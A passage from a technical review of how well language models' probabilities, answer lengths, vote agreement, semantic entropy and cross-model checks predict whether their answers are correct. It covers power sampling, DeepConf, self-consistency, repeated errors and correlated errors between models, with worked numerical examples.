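$$\mathrm{Cov}(c, \log p) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathrm{Cov}(c, \log p \mid q)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_q\big(\mathbb{E}[c \mid q],\ \mathbb{E}[\log p \mid q]\big)$$

The first term is the average link between probability and correctness among answers to the same question. The second is positive when a model's answers are more probable on the questions it answers more accurately. Length could account for part of the second term, since hard problems often need longer solutions and every extra token lowers sequence probability. But Zenn and Geiping found similar rank correlations across questions when they used the mean log-probability per token, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

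To compare answers to the same question, the researchers drew 32 answers to each one at a temperature of 0.25. Temperature controls randomness, and this setting raises each token's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results, so likely tokens dominate. The correlation between probability and correctness was positive for some questions and negative for roughly as many others. MATH500 was the only benchmark where the average correlation was positive.

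The correlation tended to be more positive for questions where more of the 32 answers were right, though it varied widely. High probability may mark an answer as typical of the model, which would make the answer likely to be right only on questions the model usually gets right. One would then need some idea of whether the model can solve a problem before knowing whether high probability suggests a right or wrong answer. Consistent with this, when Zenn and Geiping combined the answers by voting, weighting each vote by the answer's probability often gave worse results than counting all votes equally.

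These results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering. Zenn and Geiping limited answers to 3,072 tokens, and Qwen3 often hit that limit in thinking mode, so they report accuracy but no correlations for this mode. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, allowed 32,768 tokens and ran the same Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including the log-probability of the final answer's tokens. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this log-probability had a weight of +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with thinking on. The negative weight means that, with thinking on, a more confident final answer was more likely to be wrong when the other five signals were equal.

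Althoubi suggests that the reasoning has already settled the answer by that point, so the final tokens reflect only how firmly it was settled. But the reversal didn't occur in the 32-billion-parameter model, which had a negative weight in both modes. The weights also depend on the other five signals in the formula, so answer log-probability might behave differently on its own.

### Sampling more probable answers on purpose

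Best-of-$N$ by probability draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest sequence probability. As $N$ grows, the result approaches the mode, which can be empty or repetitive. Power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025) introduced for language models in *Reasoning with Sampling*, favours probable outputs less abruptly. It draws whole outputs from a sharpened version of the model's distribution:

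$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary sampling. A larger $\alpha$ shifts probability towards outputs that were already likely, and in the limit only the mode remains.

Zenn and Geiping give an identity that determines when sharpening helps. With $c(y)$ equal to 1 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones, accuracy changes at the rate

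$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[c(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(c(y),\ \log p(y \mid x)\big)$$

A small increase in $\alpha$ raises the probability of every output whose log-probability is above the current average and lowers the rest. Accuracy on a question therefore rises only while correct outputs have a higher average log-probability than incorrect ones under the current sharpened distribution. For a whole benchmark, the change in accuracy depends on the covariance between correctness and log-probability within each question, averaged over the questions. That average is the first of the two terms above, so even a strong correlation between questions doesn't make sharpening improve accuracy.

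Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, A, with probability 0.42, the right answer, B, with probability 0.40, and another wrong answer, C, with probability 0.18.

| $\alpha$ | A (wrong) | B (right) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 43.4% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 53.9% | 44.3% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 68.6% | 31.4% | 0.0% |

At $\alpha = 1$, the average log-probability is −1.040 and B's is −0.916. The covariance is B's probability times the difference, $0.40 \times 0.124 \approx 0.05$, so accuracy rises as B gains probability from C. By $\alpha = 4$, C has almost no probability left, and the average has risen to −0.905, slightly above B's log-probability. The covariance is now negative, so further sharpening lowers accuracy by moving probability from B to A.

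Best-of-$N$ already does worse here with two samples. It returns B only if neither sample is A and at least one is B, which has a probability of $0.58^2 - 0.18^2 = 30.4\%$. With eight samples, the probability falls to 1.3%.

Sharpening also acts on whole texts rather than final answers, so it can lower the share of an answer whose probability is split among several wordings. In the earlier question about 15% of 80, the right answer, 12, had two wordings with a probability of 0.25 each, and the wrong answer, 8, had one wording with a probability of 0.30. With $\alpha = 4$, the share of 12 falls from 50% to 45%, and the share of 8 rises from 30% to 46%.

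Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time. Karan and Du give an example with two-token texts made of the letters "a" and "b", where "ab" has a probability of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" never occurs. (The probabilities add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter.) With $\alpha = 2$, low-temperature sampling weights "a" by $0.40^2$ and "b" by $(0.25 + 0.25)^2$, so it starts with "b" 61% of the time. Power sampling weights "a" by $0.40^2$ and "b" by $0.25^2 + 0.25^2$, so it starts with "a" 56% of the time. It is less likely to choose a popular first token that leads only to less probable texts.

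### The gains from power sampling

Computing the power distribution exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible outputs. Karan and Du avoid this by repeatedly revising a draft. After the model writes 192 tokens, the method picks a random position and regenerates everything after it. The more probable the new version is compared with the old, the more likely it is to replace it, with a correction for how likely the model is to propose each version. After ten such attempts, the model writes another 192 tokens, and revisions can again begin anywhere in the text. On MATH500, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

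The table shows accuracy averaged over three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with $\alpha = 4$ for both low-temperature and power sampling.

| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 46.5% | 59.9% | 65.4% |
| HumanEval | 29.0% | 54.0% | 64.2% |
| GPQA | 27.6% | 31.6% | 35.7% |

The paper emphasises power sampling's gains of up to 51.9 points over ordinary sampling, but low-temperature sampling, which needs no extra computation, achieves about two-thirds of the average gain. Power sampling still did better than low-temperature sampling for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 6.6 points on average. Some of these differences are small. Qwen2.5-7B's 1.5-point gain on GPQA, for example, amounts to three of the 198 questions.

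Zenn and Geiping's results are less favourable. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across their benchmarks, even when they chose each method's best setting after seeing the results. Both papers found clear gains from power sampling on MATH500, but on Zenn and Geiping's other benchmarks it often produced answers that were more probable but less accurate. They tested more models, including many post-trained ones, and used two approximations of power sampling that need less compute. One, from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), evaluates each candidate by generating short trial continuations. Either the models or the approximations could explain the difference.

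The identity may also explain how sharpening can greatly improve on ordinary sampling even though probability is a poor guide to correctness within a question. Zenn and Geiping measured the within-question correlation on answers drawn at a temperature of 0.25, which corresponds to $\alpha = 4$. Karan and Du found that accuracy on MATH500 was highest at $\alpha = 4$ among the values they tried and changed little above 2. Near the peak in accuracy, the covariance should be close to zero, as in the example with three outputs. A correlation near zero there means further sharpening is unlikely to help, but it doesn't rule out a positive link among ordinary samples. This argument is only rough, because sharpening each token differs from sharpening whole outputs, and MATH500 was the one benchmark where Zenn and Geiping still found a positive average correlation.

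A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), states the method's general assumption that more probable continuations of a prompt tend to be right more often. The evidence supports this mainly for mathematics and moderate sharpening. Karan and Du themselves say that maximising likelihood is "not necessarily optimal for reasoning".

### Scores that use the whole distribution

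Sequence probability favours short outputs, and its average per token can favour long or repetitive ones, because repeated text is easy to predict. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that ignores which token the model chose and measures how far each prediction is from treating all tokens as equally likely. For an output of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, self-certainty is

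$$-\frac{1}{T\,|V|} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} \log\big(|V| \cdot p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The score is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the unlikely tokens become less likely. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 2.1, while 0.97, 0.028, 0.001 and 0.001 give 3.0. The top probability is the same in both cases, so the score depends heavily on how small the lowest probabilities are.

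Kang and colleagues drew 64 responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On LiveBench-Math, a set of recent mathematics problems, self-certainty barely changed with response length, while the other scores they tried, including mean log-probability, rose. Mean log-probability was also higher for responses that never reached an answer. When they used each score to pick one response, results kept improving up to 64 candidates only with self-certainty. With the other scores, results levelled off or got worse after 16.

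Self-certainty still did worse than a plain majority vote when answers could be compared directly. The table shows accuracy on MATH, the larger set that MATH500 comes from.

| How the answer is chosen | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| First response with an answer | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Response with the highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.9% | 32.9% |
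| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9% | 64.1% |

In the third row, more responses made the result much worse. An answer that occurs only once can win with one unusually high score, so extra candidates can do harm, as they did in Dalal and colleagues' wide searches. The method in the last row uses ranks to limit the effect of such outliers. It gives the response ranked $r$ out of $N$ a weight of $(N - r + 1)^{1.2}$ votes, and this weighting gained 0.3 to 0.7 points over a plain vote. Kang and colleagues compared several exponents on the same test problems, so even this gain may be slightly overstated.

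Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, looked for weak spots within long reasoning instead of averaging over all of it. Their method, DeepConf, scores each position by the $k$ most likely tokens there:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \in \text{top-}k} \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The score is high when one token has almost all the probability, because the other $k - 1$ tokens then have very low log-probabilities. DeepConf averages it over windows of up to 2,048 tokens. A response's confidence can be that of its least confident window or of its last 2,048 tokens, where a solution usually concludes. The method then weights each response's vote by its confidence, sometimes after discarding all but the most confident 10% of responses.

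Fu and colleagues tested five open reasoning models on four mathematics competitions and, for three of the models, GPQA. They generated 4,096 responses to each problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them to vote. These are the average accuracies over all 23 combinations of model and benchmark:

| Responses that vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, with equal votes | 83.0% |
| All, weighted by average confidence | 83.0% |
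| All, weighted by confidence in the last 2,048 tokens | 83.2% |
| Top 10% by confidence in the first tenth of the response | 81.9% |
| Top 10% by average confidence | 83.9% |
| Top 10% by least confident window | 84.4% |
| Top 10% by confidence in the last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

DeepConf ranks responses to the same problem, so these gains can't come from telling easy problems from hard ones. Confidence near the end of long reasoning does seem to help somewhat in identifying correct responses. But the gain averages only 1.5 points and varies widely. Keeping only the 10% of responses with the highest confidence in their last 2,048 tokens raised DeepSeek-8B's accuracy from 69.6% to 83.9% on the HMMT 2025 competition, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 82.6% to 75.7% on the AIME 2025 competition. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to problems where the most confident responses agree on a wrong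 answer.

The best-known result is 99.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 97.0% for a plain vote. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem. The reduction in computation is larger, as a version that stops a response when its confidence drops too low used 85% fewer tokens on the same test and scored 97.9%.

Althoubi also found that weighted votes were not significantly better than plain ones in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, with eight responses per problem. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Althoubi did not test discarding the less confident responses, the step behind DeepConf's gains.

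### Whether shorter reasoning is more often right

Length is the simplest score, and wrong answers have longer reasoning on average. *U-Space* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from three models on four benchmarks and found that the median wrong answer had 1.33 to 4.79 times as much reasoning, although the ranges overlapped substantially. In Althoubi's tests, ranking answers from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

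Difficulty must explain part of this, because models write more about hard problems and get more of them wrong. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) found that responses to MATH500 problems got longer as the difficulty level rose. The contrast in Althoubi's results also fits, since difficulty and solution length vary widely in open-ended mathematics, while multiple-choice answers vary less.

Signals that seem to measure something else can also reflect how difficult a question is. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH500 and found that answers with fewer of them were more likely to be right (AUROC 0.81). After adjusting for length, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

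Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) generated 20 answers per question with four reasoning models. They compared a randomly chosen answer to those with the shortest and longest reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

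| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| R1-670B | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

So question difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The longest answers were much less accurate than randomly chosen ones for every model, even though Hassid and colleagues excluded any that hit the length limit. Choosing the shortest answer helped less consistently. It raised LN-Super-49B's average accuracy by 15.7 points and QwQ-32B's by 2.2, but on AIME 2025 it lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy from 72.3% to 66.7%. On GPQA, the shortest answers ranged from 4 points more accurate than random ones to slightly less accurate, depending on the model.

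They also found that shorter reasoning changed direction less often, and that reasoning leading to correct answers did so less often even when the total length was similar. A long response may therefore be a sign that the model went wrong and tried again, in which case forcing it to stop early would not necessarily help. Harder questions still needed longer reasoning.

Taking a majority vote among several short answers worked better than relying on the shortest one. The method starts up to ten answers in parallel, stops when three have finished reasoning and takes the vote among those three. It matched or beat a vote among all the answers at nearly every sample size and was up to 33% faster.

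The relation between length and accuracy is probably nonlinear. *ThinknCheck* (2026) studied a small model that checks claims against documents and found the highest accuracy at medium lengths. However, it compared different claims and notes that length varied with their difficulty. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured each response's length relative to that of the correct answers to the same question. Length hardly mattered for questions the model nearly always or almost never got right. For questions it sometimes got right, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of the correct answers, and lower for shorter and longer responses.

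That peak results partly from how it is measured. Right answers cluster around their own average length by definition, so accuracy will peak there whenever the lengths of wrong answers are more spread out. Using the peak to choose an answer would also require knowing the average length of the right answers, which one can't calculate without knowing which answers are right.

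## Agreement between repeated answers and errors that repeat

A plain vote over repeated answers does about as well as most of the scores above. How far one can trust it depends on whether a model's mistakes differ from one sample to the next.

### From sampled answers to a vote

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* illustrates the method with a problem about the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip. The first stop is after 20 miles, and the second is 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B chose the most likely token at each step, it answered 40 because it didn't subtract the last 15 miles.

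Self-consistency samples several solutions to each question instead of one. For a question about the distance between two stops on a 60-mile trip, one solution calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. A program extracts the number after "The answer is" from each solution, and the most frequent number becomes the final answer. With 40 samples per question, this method raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Answers that appeared in a larger share of the samples were also correct more often.

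The majority vote counts final answers without checking the reasoning behind them. When asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, PaLM-540B first gave the wrong answer, yes. Two samples gave the correct answer, no, but one of them cited slightly wrong population figures.

### When the most frequent answer is wrong

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of producing that answer. With enough samples, the model's most probable answer therefore wins the vote, whether or not it is correct.

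The table shows how often the vote is right on two hypothetical questions, with ties broken at random. On the first, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. On the second, it gives the right answer 35% of the time, one wrong answer 45% of the time, and each of four other wrong answers 5% of the time.

| Samples | 40% right, errors scattered | 35% right, 45% on one error |
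|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% |
| 5 | 65% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 36% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 24% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 13% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 1% |

The model is almost equally accurate on both questions, but voting nearly always gets one right and the other wrong. Even where the errors are concentrated, a few samples help slightly because they eliminate the rare answers. After that, more samples only make the wrong answer win more often. The agreement score is also misleading, because with many samples it approaches 45% on the question that voting gets wrong and only 40% on the one it gets right.

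How fast the vote settles depends on the margin $\gamma$, the difference in probability between the two most frequent answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that with $K$ samples and $A$ possible answers, the vote returns the most frequent answer with a probability of at least

$$1 - (A - 1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}$$

With the scattered errors, the margin is 0.35, and 100 samples are enough to guarantee that the right answer is chosen at least 97% of the time. With the concentrated errors, the margin is 0.10, and it takes about 1,000 samples to guarantee that the wrong answer is chosen at least that often.

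*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to each MATH500 problem. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and that share changed little after about 64 samples. The model answered correctly more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. So on more than half of the problems where the most common answer was right, the model was usually wrong, but its wrong answers varied.

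Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of a right answer on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, while the chance of a right answer fell on 65.7% of the questions. Gains of as much as 66 or 70 points on a few questions outweighed the many losses. Some of the losses must be small, since a question counts as harmed even if its chance of a right answer falls from 2% to zero. Both models are weak at this test, where guessing would score 25%.

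### How well agreement predicts correctness

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested agreement on a larger scale. In a graduate course, 53 participants collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 50 samples for each question and setting.

Agreement predicted correctness in every setting, but weakly. Its rank correlation with whether the vote was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. One likely reason for the difference is the number of possible answers. GPQA offers four options, so a model that favours a certain position in the list can keep choosing the same option regardless of its content. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from position. AIME answers can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so samples rarely agree by chance.

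The largest model gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate. On the same GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's samples averaged 89% agreement and its most common answer was correct 48% of the time, compared with 82% and 52% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. At the same level of agreement, GPT-4.1 mini was wrong 28% of the time when instructed to reason step by step. A smaller check of three Claude models, including Claude Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

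Bahuguna's results at high agreement were no better. On the questions where Qwen2.5-7B's samples agreed most, its vote was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least. Bahuguna has no explanation for this reversal. A rule that accepted an answer if at least six of eight samples gave it, and otherwise voted among 64, was no more accurate than always voting among 64, but it used about a third fewer samples.

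### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or option letters, but two sentences can differ in every word and mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. The method samples several answers and groups two together if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a small language model trained to recognise such implications. On 300 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the model was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for another set of questions.

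The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group $c$ and computes the entropy over groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning, and it grows as the probability spreads over more groups. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also tested a simpler version in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, replacing $p(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples in each group. This version needs no token probabilities and worked about as well.

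One of their example questions asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is the protein variant KRAS G12C, but a model may sometimes say G12D. Suppose that ten samples turn out as follows:

| Meaning | Samples for each wording | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C (right) | 3, 2 and 1 | 0.6 |
| KRAS G12D (wrong) | 2 and 1 | 0.3 |
| EGFR (wrong) | 1 | 0.1 |

With natural logarithms, the entropy over the three meanings is $0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.3 \times 1.20 + 0.1 \times 2.30 = 0.90$. The entropy over the six wordings would be 1.70, which overstates the uncertainty because it counts three phrasings of the right answer as different answers. But if all ten samples had been G12D, the semantic entropy would be zero, and the model would look more reliable than it does here.

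Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. To check longer texts, they split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate claims and turned each claim into questions. Measuring the entropy of new answers to those questions identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

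They say the method detects what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed would produce a different answer. It does not detect mistakes that a model learned from erroneous training data, or systematic failures of reasoning, because these come out the same each time. They infer from the good results that confabulations are a major part of all errors, but they tested LLaMA 2, Falcon, Mistral and GPT-4, and the proportion may be different in newer models.

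Semantic entropy can also be too high. When LLaMA 2 answered a question about the launch of a television service with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated them as different meanings. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same weakness for short answers. If the method fails to detect that one answer implies another, it splits answers that belong together into separate groups, which raises the entropy. The paper also notes that ten samples take ten times as much computation as one answer.

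### Errors that come out the same every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common repeated errors are and how well different methods detect them. They took the model's greedy answer, produced by choosing the most likely token at each step, and drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong greedy answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples match its meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

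An error can meet this definition even when the model is uncertain. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and renormalizes them, so if a single token decides between a wrong answer with probability 0.75 and a right one with 0.25, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.90. The probability that all 15 samples give that wrong answer is then $0.9^{15}$, or about one in five. For some self-consistent errors, the model may therefore sometimes give the right answer at a higher temperature.

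Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. For example, if a small model makes 100 self-consistent errors and 400 inconsistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each, the share rises from 20% to 50%. A method that detects only inconsistent errors would then miss half of the larger model's errors.

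The comparison of detection methods used two test sets with equal numbers of wrong answers. The wrong answers were all inconsistent errors in one set and all self-consistent errors in the other. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
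| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The P(True) score is the probability that the model replies "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The probe is a small network that reads the model's hidden state at the last token of the answer. Tan and colleagues trained it on answers labelled right or wrong so, unlike the other methods, it needs outside information about correctness.

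Semantic entropy fails on repeated errors largely because of how the test selects them. An error counts as repeated only if all its samples have the same meaning, so its entropy is usually zero, the minimum. A right answer can at best tie with such an error, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, and right answers whose samples vary in meaning lower it. Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated errors.

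The decline of the other methods is more informative because the definition of a repeated error does not involve hidden states or token probabilities. On repeated errors, mean log-probability scored between 0.46 and 0.63 across the same models and question sets, P(True) between 0.53 and 0.75, and the probe trained on the same questions between 0.75 and 0.86. The hidden states therefore still contain some evidence, absent from the answers themselves, that a repeated answer is wrong.

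Tan and colleagues did not establish why models repeat errors, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training as possible causes. Their tests used short factual questions and models from 2024, so they don't show how many repeated errors remain in models that reason at length.

### What a second model adds

Agreement is still informative whenever a model's errors vary, and Farquhar and colleagues' results suggest that many do. A different model may help detect the errors that don't vary. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

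That figure probably overstates how independent the two models are. Llama-3.1-70B is five times as large and may know more of the answers. The overlap also counts only cases where Llama repeated the error consistently, so an error it made in most of its samples would not count.

Tan and colleagues used the second model as a verifier. It reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe reads the verifier's hidden state. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores:

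$$(1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on separate validation data. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87. When they trained the probes on the other question set, it rose from 0.73 to 0.83. Detection of repeated errors improved for all four models on both sets.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the second model being different. Tan and colleagues tried four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors in SciQ, where Qwen's own probe scored 0.825.

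| Second model | Weight on the second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

Llama-3.2-3B is the best evidence that a different model can add useful information, because its probe was worse than Qwen2.5-7B's own, but combining the two worked better than using either alone. With the large models, nearly all of the gain came from the second model alone. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting put no weight on the first model, so a stronger model was checking a weaker one from the same family.

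### How far models share their errors

Other studies find much more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. This doesn't contradict the 9.6%, because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options.

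More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so the study's measure corrects for this. It is zero when two models agree as much as independent models with the same accuracy would, and it rose with capability.

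A second model is a less reliable judge when it shares the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

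Newer models' errors overlap to a similar degree, and using models from different companies reduces the overlap only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a mix of benchmarks. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families.

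One can translate such correlations into an effective number of independent opinions. If each pair of $n$ opinions has an error correlation of $\rho$, their average is about as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this for rough numerical estimates. Two estimates from the same model had an error correlation of 0.906, and two from different models 0.591. Thirty estimates are then worth 1.10 independent ones if they come from one model and 1.65 if they come from different models. A second model does add evidence, but far less than a count of the answers suggests.

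The samples from one model were nonetheless independent in the usual sense. Once the model's average error on a question was subtracted, the remaining errors of two samples were almost uncorrelated. But the estimates shared an error on each question, which sampling again could not remove. The same paper notes that mistakes in the answer key would also look like errors shared by all the models.

Correlated errors don't always prevent a vote from finding the truth. *Odds Law* (2026) considers voters who share a cause of error, such as a type of question that misleads them all. As the number of voters grows, the majority ends up wrong exactly when the shared cause makes each voter right less than half the time. Suppose a tenth of questions are misleading, and voters are right 30% of the time on those and 80% of the time on the rest. A single voter is then right 75% of the time. With a very large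 number of voters, the majority is right on every ordinary question and wrong on every misleading one, so its accuracy is 90%, and adding more voters won't raise it. This applies when an answer needs more than half the votes to win. If the most frequent answer wins instead, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes when the errors are scattered.

In multiple-choice tests, models that miss a question often choose the same wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that they did so 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models also pulled the vote down, and one can identify the best model only by grading the answers.

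Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5, on 330 problems from MATH500, and all of them got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. Voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, can therefore get at most 94.8% of these problems right. With only 17 such failures, the true rate of problems that every model fails could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine this limit. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair has an error correlation of zero. All three fail together on one question in eight if they are independent, never if the number of wrong models is always zero or two, and on one question in four if that number is always one or three. For the 67 models, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the rate Chen observed.

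## What models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy

Comparing a model's answers across samples doesn't reveal a mistake it makes in all of them, so researchers have trained models to predict whether they will be right. Training improves these predictions a lot. On unfamiliar subjects, though, the trained models mostly predict how consistently they will answer.

### Asking a model about its own answers

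In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two ways for a model to estimate its own accuracy. The first, P(True), is the probability that the model labels its own answer true. Tan and colleagues later tested this measure on repeated errors. The second is P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". An extra output added to the model estimates, from the question alone, how likely the model is to answer correctly.

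"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question, by sampling 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the ideal prediction was two-thirds. This target is the rate at which the model answers correctly, which can differ from whether it knows the answer. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time if it picked whole numbers in that range at random.

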